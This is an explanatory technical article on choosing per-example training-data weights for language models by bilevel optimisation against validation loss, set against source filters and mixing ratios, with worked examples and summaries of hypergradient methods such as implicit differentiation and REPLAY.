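# Learning training-data weights from validation performance, compared with filtering data by source

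## Background: weighted training, held-out data and data sources

Data weighting means letting some examples count more than others when training a machine-learning model. The training data of a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, comes from web crawls, code repositories, books, paid annotators and, increasingly, other models. Some of this data helps the model and some harms it. Developers mostly handle this with rules about where the data comes from, such as leaving out certain websites or making a fifth of the training text mathematics. The alternative is to have an algorithm search for the weights that make the trained model do best on examples held back from training.

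### Training as a weighted average

Training starts from a loss function, which puts a number on how wrong a model's output is for one example. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Averaging the loss over all n training examples gives the quantity that Hardt and Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), call the empirical risk:

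L(θ) = (1/n) × [loss₁(θ) + loss₂(θ) + … + lossₙ(θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. (Parameters often go by the name "weights" too, which is unfortunate, because the weights of data weighting belong to the examples and not to the model.) Training lowers L in small steps. At each step the computer picks an example at random, or in practice a small batch, and works out the gradient of its loss, meaning the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

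θ ← θ − η × (gradient of lossᵢ at θ)

The small positive number η sets the length of the step. A large model goes through a great many such steps.

Weighting changes one thing. Each example i gets a non-negative number wᵢ, and training now minimises

w₁ × loss₁(θ) + w₂ × loss₂(θ) + … + wₙ × lossₙ(θ)

When every weight is 1/n, this is the ordinary average. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so doubling an example's weight doubles its contribution to the gradient.

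*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for comparing such methods, describes two common practices as special cases of this formula. Dropping an example is the same as giving it weight 0, since its gradient then adds nothing to any step. Fixing the share of training that each source supplies is the same as giving every example in a source the same weight, equal to the source's share divided by its number of examples. Suppose a developer has 900 web pages and 100 mathematics problems and wants half of training to come from each source. Every web page gets 0.5/900, or about 0.00056, and every problem gets 0.5/100, or 0.005. A mathematics problem then counts nine times as much as a web page, and all web pages count the same regardless of quality. In the general case, each wᵢ can vary freely.

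Weighting examples gives the same training objective as dropping or repeating them, but the procedures can differ in practice. Dropping an example before training saves the computation needed to process it, whereas a method that sets weights during training must run every example through the model at least far enough to compute its loss, as Liang and colleagues point out. Repeating an example can also produce different results from giving it more weight. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) compare the two and find that sampling more often tends to work better when each training step uses a random sample of the data. A rough intuition is that giving a mathematics problem nine times the weight produces an occasional step nine times too long, while showing it nine times as often produces nine steps of normal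 length, each of which can correct the one before. Differences in results between a weighting method and a sampling method may therefore be partly due to step length.

### Training, validation and test sets

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so its training loss is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Developers therefore split their data into three sets. Gradient steps fit the model's parameters to the training set. The validation set is used to choose everything else, such as the model size, the step length, when to stop training and, where an algorithm learns them, the example weights. Developers use the test set only after those choices are final, to measure the performance they report.

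Choosing a model and measuring its performance require separate held-out sets, even though the model trained on neither. Suppose a thousand people answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each can expect 50 right answers, but the best of the thousand will have about 66. On 100 fresh questions, that person will again get about 50. When a model is chosen for its validation score, that score is also partly luck, though partly real, and only examples that had no part in the choice can be used to separate the two.

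Held-out performance becomes less reliable when earlier results on the held-out set guide later choices. In an example from *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, k predictors that guess at random are each checked on the same n held-out examples. Those that do no better than chance are discarded, and the rest vote. The vote does no better than chance on new data, but on the held-out set it beats chance by an amount that grows like √(k/n). If the k predictors were instead fixed in advance and only scored, the gap between held-out and true performance would be at most about √(log k/n). For a thousand predictors and ten thousand examples, the first gap is about twelve times the second, ignoring constants. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) also warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that repeated adaptive use of a held-out set easily leads to overfitting, which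 means fitting the accidents of that set.

In practice the damage has often been smaller than the theory allows. On Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, competitors submit predictions repeatedly against a public held-out set, and a separate set, used once, decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled images. Every model was less accurate on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old ones still did better. Hardt and Recht attribute this partly to the models resembling one another, since people submit variations on a few designs, rather than random guesses, and those variations make similar mistakes.

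It is doubtful how far this reassurance extends to learned weights. A Kaggle competitor gets back one score per submission, whereas an algorithm that learns weights uses the slope of the validation loss with respect to each weight, and there may be as many weights as training examples. The algorithm therefore gets much more information from the validation set and has many more values to fit to it. However much overfitting this causes, a low validation loss proves little once the weights have been tuned to lower it, so the evidence has to come from the test set.

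### Effective sample size

Uneven weights also have a price. If a handful of examples carries most of the weight, the model in effect learns from that handful, however large the pile. Statisticians have a standard summary of this, the effective sample size. Scale the weights so that they sum to 1, square each, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the result:

effective sample size = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

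With 100 equal weights, each weight is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001. The squares add up to 0.01, so the effective sample size is 1/0.01, or 100. If one example instead has a weight of 0.5 and the other 99 share the rest equally, each of those gets about 0.00505. The heavy example then contributes 0.25 to the sum of squares and the other 99 contribute about 0.0025 in total, so the effective sample size falls to 1/0.2525, or about 3.96.

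The survey statistician Leslie Kish defined the effective sample size in 1965 to judge the precision of survey samples, and researchers later applied it to weighted averages in simulation. An estimate's standard error, its typical distance from the right answer over repeated runs, scales as one over the square root of the effective sample size, according to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025). Reducing the effective sample size from 100 to four therefore makes the error about five times larger. Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) train dialogue models on a mix of real and machine-generated conversations. In *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, they prove an upper bound on the time a trained model needs to complete a task. One term of the bound has the same square root in its denominator, so concentrating the weights loosens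 the bound unless the favoured conversations are good enough to compensate.

The formula for effective sample size deserves some caution. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) find that its derivation for use in simulation relies on so many approximations that they doubt it is even a reasonable estimate of the intended quantity. Their most relevant criticism here is that it depends only on the weights. A hundred equally weighted copies of one sentence therefore have an effective sample size of 100, the maximum possible. This matters for web text because repetition is common there. Studies cited in *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) found that between 3% and 14% of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) are in passages that recur almost word for word in several documents. The formula also doesn't distinguish four excellent examples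 from four terrible ones. A low value is still a good reason to check which examples have most of the weight, but a high value is little evidence that the examples are varied or good.

### Source filters, mixing ratios and quality filters

The source of an example is the website, named dataset, or team of human annotators it came from, or the model that generated it.

A source-based filter keeps or drops examples by their source alone, often for legal reasons or to respect consent. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, respects robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists the crawlers and pages that are off limits. If an owner opts out this year, the Apertus team also removes copies of the same pages from earlier crawls. Such a rule can leave most of the data in place. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) reports that removing all pages that barred a list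 of crawlers as of January 2025 shrank the web corpus FineWeb-Edu by 8% of its tokens. The amount removed depends heavily on how the filter treats sources nobody has checked. For MINT-1T, a collection of images and text, the Apertus team calculated that excluding known opt-outs removes about 2%, while admitting only domains already in its robots.txt database would discard about 96%. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) follows the stricter approach and admits only public-domain and openly licensed text. For web pages, its team checked the thousand largest domains by hand and kept those where everything carried a Creative Commons licence.

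A mixing ratio fixes the share of training drawn from each source and treats all examples within a source alike. Developers commonly set it by hand after a few trials. *Jais 2* (2026) describes this process for a family of Arabic-centred models. The team tried several mixes on a model of 2.7 billion parameters and scaled two candidates up to 6.7 billion. It then chose a different mix: 28% Arabic, 40% web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic data. This mix had eight percentage points more Arabic and eight fewer of synthetic data than the nearer candidate, because the team also wanted to use all the Arabic text it had. Other developers choose very different mixes. According to figures in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), general web text made up 76.9% of the first-stage mix for OLMo 3 and 92.6% for Marin, both open language models.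 *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) notes that the choice of mix substantially affects performance and that trial and error is expensive. For these reasons, some researchers learn the ratios too.

A content-based quality filter selects documents by their text. In the common method, which *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes, a developer picks a set of documents as examples of high quality and trains a classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web text. The classifier scores every document between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles the chosen set, and the developer keeps the top-scoring fraction. *CuraWeb* (2026) instead uses four scores, for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes any document that falls below the threshold on any one of them. That step cut the collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. The meaning of such scores is less clear than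 the word "quality" suggests. Wu observes that the field has no agreed definition of data quality, and that some studies count diversity as part of it while others treat diversity separately.

Source filters judge text by its origin, while quality filters judge it by its content. They are easy to confuse because both shrink the dataset and many pipelines use both. *EngGPT2* (2026) uses both kinds of judgement to remove copyrighted text. A list of barred domains, including the BBC's, removes every page at those addresses, and separate pattern detectors search the text for copyright symbols and phrases such as "All rights reserved". The domain list misses a newspaper article pasted into a blog, though the detectors may catch it, and it removes a freely licensed essay on a barred site without checking the text.

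None of these methods measures how an individual example affects the trained model. A source filter selects text by where it came from, and a quality filter selects it by its resemblance to approved text. The Jais team did measure how its choices affected trained models, but only for whole recipes. Measuring the effect of individual examples may be useful because quality can vary widely within a source. Verma and colleagues make this argument for machine-generated conversations in particular, since the same generator produces both good and useless ones. They choose the weights that give the trained model the lowest possible validation loss, which requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. However, validation loss does not show whether a publisher agreed to the use of its articles, and it is only as good a guide as the validation set. This leaves open whether an example's influence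 on a model should depend on its source or on its measured effect on the trained model.

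## The bilevel objective and what its solution means

The search for the best weights has two levels. The inner problem is weighted training with a fixed list of weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ):

θ*(w) = the θ that minimises w₁ × loss₁(θ) + … + wₙ × lossₙ(θ)

The outer problem is the choice of w. If F(θ) is the average validation loss of a model with parameters θ, the task is to

minimise F(θ*(w)) over all w with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

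The weights affect the validation loss F only by changing the model that training produces, so finding the exact loss for a single candidate w takes a full training run.

Ivanova and Ablin state the problem in this form in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (2023), but the idea is older. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (2017) describes a "data hyper-cleaning" experiment that corrupted the labels of 2,500 training examples, gave every training example its own weight, and chose the weights to reduce the error on clean validation data. At first the procedure discarded mainly corrupted examples, but later it also discarded some clean ones. Du, Li and Yang start from the same problem in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026), but they divide the training loss by the sum of the weights instead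 of requiring the weights to sum to 1.

Fixing the sum of the weights excludes no useful solution, because only the ratios between weights matter. Doubling every weight doubles the training loss at every θ, so the same θ still minimizes it. If every weight were zero, every θ would have the same training loss and the data would have no influence. Requiring a fixed sum rules out this trivial solution, as Xiao and Chen (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding of Offline Data Selection and Online Self-refining Generation*.

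### An example with three training points

Suppose the model is a single number θ, an estimate of a mean. The training points are 1, 2 and 5, and the validation set is the single value 2. The loss at a point x is ½(θ − x)². The weighted training loss is then lowest at the weighted average of the points:

θ*(w) = 1 × w₁ + 2 × w₂ + 5 × w₃

Equal weights give θ = 8/3, or about 2.67, which is too high. The validation loss is ½ × 0.67², or about 0.22.

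To see which weights to raise, consider what a little extra weight on a point x does. It pulls the average towards x at a rate of x − θ. Validation loss, in turn, changes at a rate of θ − 2 as θ moves. Multiplying the two rates gives the hypergradient, the derivative of validation loss with respect to that point's weight:

- for the point at 1: 0.67 × (−1.67) = −1.11
- for the point at 2: 0.67 × (−0.67) = −0.44
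- for the point at 5: 0.67 × 2.33 = +1.56

A negative value means that more weight on the point would lower validation loss, so a downhill step moves weight from 5 to 1 and 2. The point at 1 gains more than the point at 2, even though 2 is exactly the target, because the current average is too high and 1 pulls it down more. The hypergradient measures how a point would shift the current model, not how closely the point resembles the validation data.

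The example also has many solutions. Weights of (0, 1, 0) give θ = 2 and zero validation loss. Weights of (0.75, 0, 0.25) give the same result, although they leave out the one training point that matches the target. The point at 1 is one unit below the target and the point at 5 is three units above it, so their errors cancel whenever 1 has three times the weight of 5. Every mixture of these two weightings is also a solution.

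The solution an algorithm reaches depends on its starting point and update rule. Ivanova and Ablin use mirror descent, which multiplies each weight by exp(−step size × hypergradient) and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With equal starting weights and small steps, it ends near (0.48, 0.36, 0.16). The effective sample size there is about 2.6, compared with 1 for (0, 1, 0) and 1.6 for (0.75, 0, 0.25). The objective does not favour the weighting that draws on more data, because validation loss is zero for all three.

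### Why weights instead of a subset

A developer filtering a dataset must decide whether to keep each example, and could try to optimise those decisions directly. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of filtering as finding the subset of the training data that gives the lowest expected held-out loss after a set number of training steps. Even a hundred examples have more than 10³⁰ non-empty subsets. Calian and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for linear models. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows as a fixed power of the number of examples.

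Choosing the best subset of training data can be hard even when the model only estimates a mean. Subtracting the target, 2, from each training point gives −1, 0 and 3. A subset has a mean of exactly 2 when its shifted values add up to zero. Deciding whether any subset of a list of integers adds up to zero is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Good algorithms solve many instances quickly, but they rely on each point's contribution being additive. Contributions aren't additive in a neural network, and scoring a subset requires training on it.

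*Coresets via Bilevel Optimization for Continual Learning and Streaming* (2020) considers building the subset greedily, one example at a time, but finds this impractical for general losses because each addition requires solving a bilevel problem for every remaining candidate. Picking 1,000 examples out of a million would mean solving about a billion of these problems.

Allowing weights between 0 and 1 makes the problem smooth. Changing a weight from 0.40 to 0.41 changes validation loss slightly, so an algorithm can follow the slope. Calian and colleagues make the change in three steps. First, they choose examples within each small training batch instead of choosing one subset of the whole dataset. They then replace each yes or no with a number between 0 and 1, and make the numbers in a batch sum to 1. Finally, they train a second model to compute an example's weight from its text, so they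 don't need to store a weight for every example.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another version, in which wᵢ is the probability of keeping example i. This version also gives usable gradients, though they can be very noisy. A subset drawn using good probabilities may still be bad.

The relaxed problem is still not easy to solve, because validation loss is not in general a convex function of the weights. An algorithm may stop at weights that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. This cannot happen in the three-point example, where validation loss is convex because θ*(w) is a plain weighted average.

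Turning weights back into a subset can also undo the gain. Suppose an algorithm returns (0.75, 0, 0.25), and the developer keeps the two points with positive weight and trains on them equally. The estimate is then 3 and the validation loss is 0.5, more than twice the loss from training on all three points equally. The 2017 hyper-cleaning experiment also kept the examples with positive weight, and Calian and colleagues drop the lowest-rated share of each batch. This conversion is reasonable when low weights mark corrupted examples, but risky when the weights work by balancing one example's error against another's.

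### When the density ratio is a solution

In the ideal case of unlimited data, a smooth density p(x) describes the training data, and another, q(x), describes the target data from which the validation examples come. A weighting function ω(x) replaces the list of weights. Ivanova and Ablin prove that the density ratio, ω(x) = q(x)/p(x), is a solution to the bilevel problem. Their proof requires that both levels use the same loss and that the training data covers everything in the target data, so that p(x) is positive wherever q(x) is.

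1. For any weighting function, the weighted training loss is the integral of loss(θ; x) × ω(x) × p(x) over all x.
2. Put q(x)/p(x) in place of ω(x). The p(x) cancels and leaves the integral of loss(θ; x) × q(x), which is the validation loss F(θ).
3. Training on the weighted data therefore minimises F itself, and ends at a θ where F is as low as it can be.
4. Any other weighting function also leads to some θ, and no θ has a lower F. So no other weighting function does better.

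The earlier collection has 900 web pages and 100 mathematics problems. If the target data is half web pages and half mathematics, and the texts within each source are like those in the target, the density ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for every web page and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for every problem. A problem then counts nine times as much as a web page, as it did under the fixed mixing ratio of one half. So when the training data differs from the target only in the proportions of its sources, weighting by source with the right mixing ratio is already optimal in this ideal case. Weights for individual examples could improve on it only where the texts within a source differ from those in the target, or where the data or the training is limited.

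The proof shows that the density ratio is a solution, but not that it is the only one, and sometimes no weighting is needed. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the questions in the training data differ from those in the target data but the right answers to any given question follow the same pattern in both. If the model can represent that pattern exactly, ordinary unweighted training is the best possible method up to a constant factor. Weighting can help when the model is too limited to do so, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve, because the weights then determine where the errors fall.

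Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models come close to the favourable case because they are so flexible. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) argues that models too limited for their data do occur in practice. Low-quality data is a separate problem. If the training set has wrong answers to questions that have correct answers in the target set, the relationship between questions and answers differs between the two sets, and the result of Ge and colleagues does not apply however flexible the model is.

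*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves a comparable result for mislabelled data. The training data are pairs of answers, each with a label marking the better one, and some labels are wrong. The paper shows that the best weights could, in principle, recover the model that correct labels would have produced. Calculating those weights directly would require the error rates, which are unknown in practice.

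### What breaks with finite data

With finite data the density ratio may be undefined. In the three-point example, a third of the training data and all of the validation data are at 2, so the ratio is 3 at that point and 0 at the others, which gives the weights (0, 1, 0). If the training point at 2 is removed, the ratio is undefined because the validation data lies where there is no training data. The bilevel problem still has a solution, with weights of 0.75 on 1 and 0.25 on 5. A held-out document seldom has an exact copy in the training set, so for text the ratio is almost always undefined, and estimating one requires first deciding which documents count as alike.

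Even when the ratio is known, it is usually not the best choice for a limited training set. It corrects the bias that comes from training on the wrong proportions, but it does so by relying heavily on whatever is rare, which makes the trained model sensitive to a few examples. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, derive the best compromise for a linear regression on two groups whose average outcomes differ by a gap g:

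best share of the weight for a group = (target share + c × training share) / (1 + c)

c = σ²(d + 1) / (n × g² × p(1 − p))

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of input features, σ² the variance of the noise, and p the group's share of the training data. The formula is an approximation for large n. For example, suppose a group makes up 10% of the training data and half of the target data, there are 49 features, and the noise variance and the gap both equal 1. With 500 training examples, c is about 1.11 and the group should get 29% of the weight, whereas the density ratio would give it 50%. With 50,000 examples, it should get 49.6%. The bilevel objective can find such compromises because it scores the model trained on the limited data.

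That advantage depends on the validation set, which is a finite sample. The estimate θ = 2 has zero loss on the one validation value, but if the next held-out value is 4, the loss on it is 2.

Finite training time matters too. When the training and target data have the same distribution, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so there is no mismatch for the weights to correct. Calian and colleagues chose this case for all their experiments, so any improvement they find must come from something other than matching the target distribution, such as faster learning. They argue that training seldom reaches the best possible parameters, and that a model may learn faster if it skips examples it has already learnt.

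### When one set of weights allows many models

Ivanova and Ablin assume that the loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, so that each w leads to exactly one θ*(w). Neural networks violate this assumption because their training loss has many lowest points. This means θ*(w) is not properly defined, as Grangier, Ablin and Hannun (2023) observe in *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization*. Two models can have nearly the same training loss and very different validation losses.

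One repair, the optimistic formulation, defines the value of w as the lowest validation loss among all the models that minimise the weighted training loss. Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) approximate this in *Select-then-differentiate* by running several versions of the inner training and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss before they update the data weights. In one experiment they trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on Chinese and English instructions, using validation and test sets that were 60% Chinese. ScaleBiO, an earlier bilevel method, learned a weight of 62.3% for Chinese and had a test loss of 2.371. Their method learned a weight of 51.4%, which is further from the test set's 60%, but had a lower test loss of 2.298.

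Most of the improvement over equal weights, which gave a test loss of 2.407, probably came from how the methods trained and selected their models. A shift of 1.4 percentage points can hardly account for so large a difference, so the result doesn't show that 51.4% is the better mixture.

Xiao and Chen call a training example useful if some model fits it perfectly and is also optimal on the validation set. Using the optimistic formulation, they prove that if at least one useful example exists, every optimal weighting gives zero weight to all examples that are not useful. They assume that some model fits every training example perfectly and that some model fits the whole validation set perfectly, though no model has to do both.

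Putting all the weight on one useful example makes the lowest possible validation loss attainable, so any optimal weighting must attain it too. Under the first assumption, the resulting model also fits every positively weighted example perfectly, which makes all of those examples useful. However, an optimal weighting can give some useful examples zero weight, because putting all the weight on just one of them is already optimal.

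The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of a perfect fit, as the three-point example shows. No single θ fits 1, 2 and 5 at once. By Xiao and Chen's definition, the points at 1 and 5 are useless because fitting either one perfectly means missing the target, yet together they give exactly the right answer. The theorem is therefore more plausible for a large model fine-tuned on a small dataset than for a model trained on a large body of ordinary text, which can't be fit perfectly because the next word is partly unpredictable.

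### How other weighting rules differ

Several other methods also weight examples, but they serve different goals and need different information. This table applies them to the same three points. The two loss-based rules start from equal weights and make one update.

| Rule | Information it needs | Weights on 1, 2 and 5 | Resulting θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | Validation examples and a model to train | (0, 1, 0), (0.75, 0, 0.25) or any mixture of the two | 2 |
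| Density ratio | Examples from the target, or known proportions | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Weight proportional to loss | Training losses | (0.32, 0.05, 0.63) | 3.56 |
| Weight proportional to 1/√loss | Training losses | (0.24, 0.59, 0.17) | 2.27 |
| Lowest worst-case loss | A division of the training data into groups | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 3 |

Density-ratio weighting compares two collections of data and needs no feedback from the model being trained. The classifiers behind many quality filters approximate it. If an ideal classifier learns from equal numbers of target and ordinary documents, a score of 0.9 means that such a document is nine times as common in the target data as in the ordinary data. The document's weight does not change as the main model learns. The bilevel approach can adapt its weights to the main model, which Grangier and colleagues regard as a strength.

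Loss-based curricula change the weights during training according to the model's current loss on each example or source. They need no validation set, so they have no information about the target. Their rules can even be opposites. Liang and colleagues describe a method that gives more weight to examples with higher loss, whereas *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) gives more weight to sources with lower running loss, in inverse proportion to the square root of that loss. The second rule does well in the table only because the target happens to be near the middle of the data. If the validation value had been 5, the rule would have moved θ the wrong way.

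Worst-case weighting, also called distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the model's highest loss on any group. It suits a developer who does not know which group will matter most in use. Holstege and colleagues note that the standard version requires a group label for every training example. DoReMi, a method for setting one weight per source, builds on the same idea. If each of the three points is its own group, the best worst-case estimate is 3, halfway between the extremes, and the point that equals the validation value gets no weight.

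## How the effect of a weight on validation loss is computed

In the three-point example, the trained model was a weighted average, so a formula gave the change in the model for a change in each weight. Neural networks have no such formula. A developer could raise one weight slightly, retrain the model and measure the change in validation loss, but with a million examples, a single update of the weights would take a million extra training runs. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) uses a version of this approach for cases where the training procedure is a black box. The method must solve the inner problem one more time for every weight, so it is feasible for ten sources but impractical for a million examples.

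The other methods obtain the hypergradients of all the weights together. They differ mainly in how much later training they take into account.

### Implicit differentiation

Suppose training has reached the minimum of the weighted loss. Write gᵢ for the gradient of lossᵢ there. At a minimum the weighted gradients cancel:

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ = 0

Now raise wᵢ by a small amount ε. At the old parameters the sum is no longer zero but εgᵢ, so the parameters have to shift until it is zero again. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, determines how far. A small shift δ changes the total gradient by Hδ, so the new minimum is where Hδ = −εgᵢ, which gives δ = −εH⁻¹gᵢ. If v is the gradient of the validation loss F, this shift changes F by v · δ. Dividing by ε gives the hypergradient:

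hypergradient for wᵢ = −gᵢ · (H⁻¹v)

In the three-point example, H is 1, and the formula gives −(2.67 − 5) × 0.67 = +1.56 for the point at 5, the same value as before.

With more than one parameter, H⁻¹ can reverse the sign of the hypergradient. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the training loss curves steeply in the first (second derivative 5) and only slightly in the second (0.02). If the validation gradient v is (1, 1) and one example's gradient is (3, −0.1), then H⁻¹v is (0.2, 50) and the hypergradient is −(3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 50) = +4.4. Extra weight on the example therefore raises validation loss, even though the larger component of its gradient contributes to lowering it. The smaller component has more effect because even a small gradient moves the parameter a long way in the flat direction, while the other examples' gradients soon offset the extra weight in the steep one.

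For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so no algorithm computes the full matrix. The usual approach solves Hz = v for z by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only needs products of H with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradient calculations. Because z is the same for every example, after solving for it once, each hypergradient requires only the example's gradient and its inner product with z. Memory use does not grow with the number of training steps, because the formula uses only the final model.

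The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Training of large language models usually stops well short of a minimum, and H may have no inverse if the loss is flat in some directions. Masiha and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H, which makes the calculation stable but slightly biases the result. Hessian products can also require too much memory. In *ScaleBiO*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried SOBA, an earlier bilevel method that needs these products, on three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it ran out of memory on all three.

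### Looking one step ahead

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, avoided the Hessian by looking only one training step ahead. For each batch, their method considers a trial step in which every example has an adjustable weight εᵢ:

θ′ = θ − η × (ε₁g₁ + ε₂g₂ + …)

It then asks how F(θ′) would change if εᵢ rose slightly from zero. The chain rule gives

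hypergradient for εᵢ = −η × (gᵢ · v)

This is the implicit formula with the step length η in place of H⁻¹. An example gets a positive weight if its gradient has a positive dot product with the gradient of the validation batch. The method sets all other weights to zero, scales the positive weights to sum to 1, and takes the real training step with them.

Ren and colleagues show that, for one layer of a simple network, the alignment between a training example's gradient and a validation example's gradient, measured by their inner product, equals the similarity of the two examples' inputs to the layer times the similarity of the error signals passed back to it. A training example that resembles a validation example but has the wrong label therefore gets a negative score.

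In the three-point example, starting from θ = 2.67, the rule gives weights of about (0.71, 0.29, 0). The method recalculates the weights at every step. When θ reaches 2, the validation gradient is zero, so all the weights are zero and training stops. More generally, Ren and colleagues prove that validation loss never rises if the steps are short enough and every step uses the whole validation set. They argue that the method differs from training on the validation set because each step can only combine gradients of training examples.

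The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training and needs no separate search for weights, but it assumes that what helps after one step also helps at the end of training. In the two-parameter example with η = 0.1, the one-step hypergradient is −0.1 × (3 − 0.1) = −0.29, whereas the implicit formula gives +4.4. Both are correct, because increasing the training example's weight lowers validation loss at the next step but raises it once training has settled.

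### Backpropagation through a few steps

A longer look ahead has to track how the effect of a weight builds up. Let sᵢ be the change in the parameters per unit of extra weight on example i. If every training step uses the full weighted loss, each step updates sᵢ as follows:

sᵢ ← sᵢ − ηHsᵢ − ηgᵢ

The last term is the example's own effect at this step, and the middle term is the effect of all the examples, which pulls the parameters back towards the old minimum. After T steps the hypergradient is v · sᵢ. Starting from sᵢ = 0, one step gives the rule of Ren and colleagues. With a constant H and a small enough η, sᵢ converges to −H⁻¹gᵢ, where the two terms cancel, and this gives the implicit formula. Increasing the number of steps T, often called the horizon, therefore moves the result from the one-step rule towards the implicit formula.

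Tracking sᵢ forwards would take a vector as large as the model for every weight. Algorithms with many weights instead run the T steps, store the intermediate results, and carry v backwards through them, which yields every hypergradient in one pass. This is the same backpropagation that computes ordinary gradients, applied to training itself. As Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, explain, a plain implementation needs memory proportional to

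T × (activations + parameters + optimiser state)

where the activations are the values inside the network during one step, and the optimiser state is whatever the training algorithm carries over, such as running averages of past gradients. Computing time also grows in proportion to T.

Calian and colleagues use T = 2 for DataRater. Their inner models have 400 million parameters, and the weighting function is a network with 50 million. The inner model keeps training from one update of the weighting function to the next, but they compute each hypergradient as if the model's state two steps earlier were fixed, which leaves out the effect of earlier weights on that state. To steady the updates, they average them over eight inner models and restart these models periodically, so that the weighting function has to work at different stages of training. Training the weighting function takes about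 58% of the computation needed to train one language model with a billion parameters.

They could do this partly because of MixFlow-MG, which Kemaev and colleagues introduced. Going backwards through a training step requires multiplying a vector by the Hessian. Standard software backpropagates through the gradient calculation, which is itself a backpropagation, and stores the intermediate results of both. Because the Hessian is symmetric, multiplying from the left or the right gives the same numbers. MixFlow-MG rearranges the training step so that the software can multiply from the other side, which lets it carry a directional derivative forwards through the gradient calculation and store much less.

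The change leaves the hypergradient the same apart from rounding. In modern setups, it reduced memory use by a factor of more than ten and running time by up to 25%, and required altering only a few lines of code. Computation still grows with the number of steps, T, so the technique makes two or eight steps practical for larger models, but is not enough by itself to make thousands of steps practical.

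### Whole runs and long segments

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, differentiate through an entire training run. The backward pass needs the model's state at every step, in reverse order. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training:

1. Divide the run into k equal segments, train once, and save only the state at the start of each segment.
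2. Go to the last segment, rerun it, and divide it into k parts in the same way.
3. Repeat until k consecutive states are in memory, then carry the gradient back through them and delete them.
4. Move to the part before and continue until the start of the run.

For a run of T steps, REPLAY stores on the order of k × logₖT states and trains the model 1 + logₖT times. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, that is about 64 states and three training runs. For a model with a billion parameters and the Adam optimiser, one state takes about 12 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so 64 states take less than 0.8 terabytes, compared with about 12 terabytes for all 1,024. The order of the data and every random choice must be fixed in advance so that rerun steps recreate the original states.

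An exact hypergradient can still be useless if the final model depends erratically on the training setup, because the slope at one point then doesn't predict the effect of a small but finite change. Engstrom and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied REPLAY to standard training routines, and it often returned infinite values. They therefore devised a test that uses three training runs. The test changes the setup slightly, changes it again by the same amount, and checks whether the model's parameters moved in the same direction both times.

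Widening an image classifier's network, scaling down its final output and moving its normalisation layers each made training smoother by this measure. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best. Hypergradients also tended to work better for optimisation when training was smoother, so a developer who wants to differentiate through a training run may have to change the training recipe first.

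Engstrom and colleagues used the method to decide how many copies of each example to include in a training set. Their algorithm gives every example a tiny extra weight at one chosen training step and differentiates the final model's loss with respect to these weights. For a random fraction of the examples, it adds a copy if the derivative is negative and removes one if it is positive, then retrains the model.

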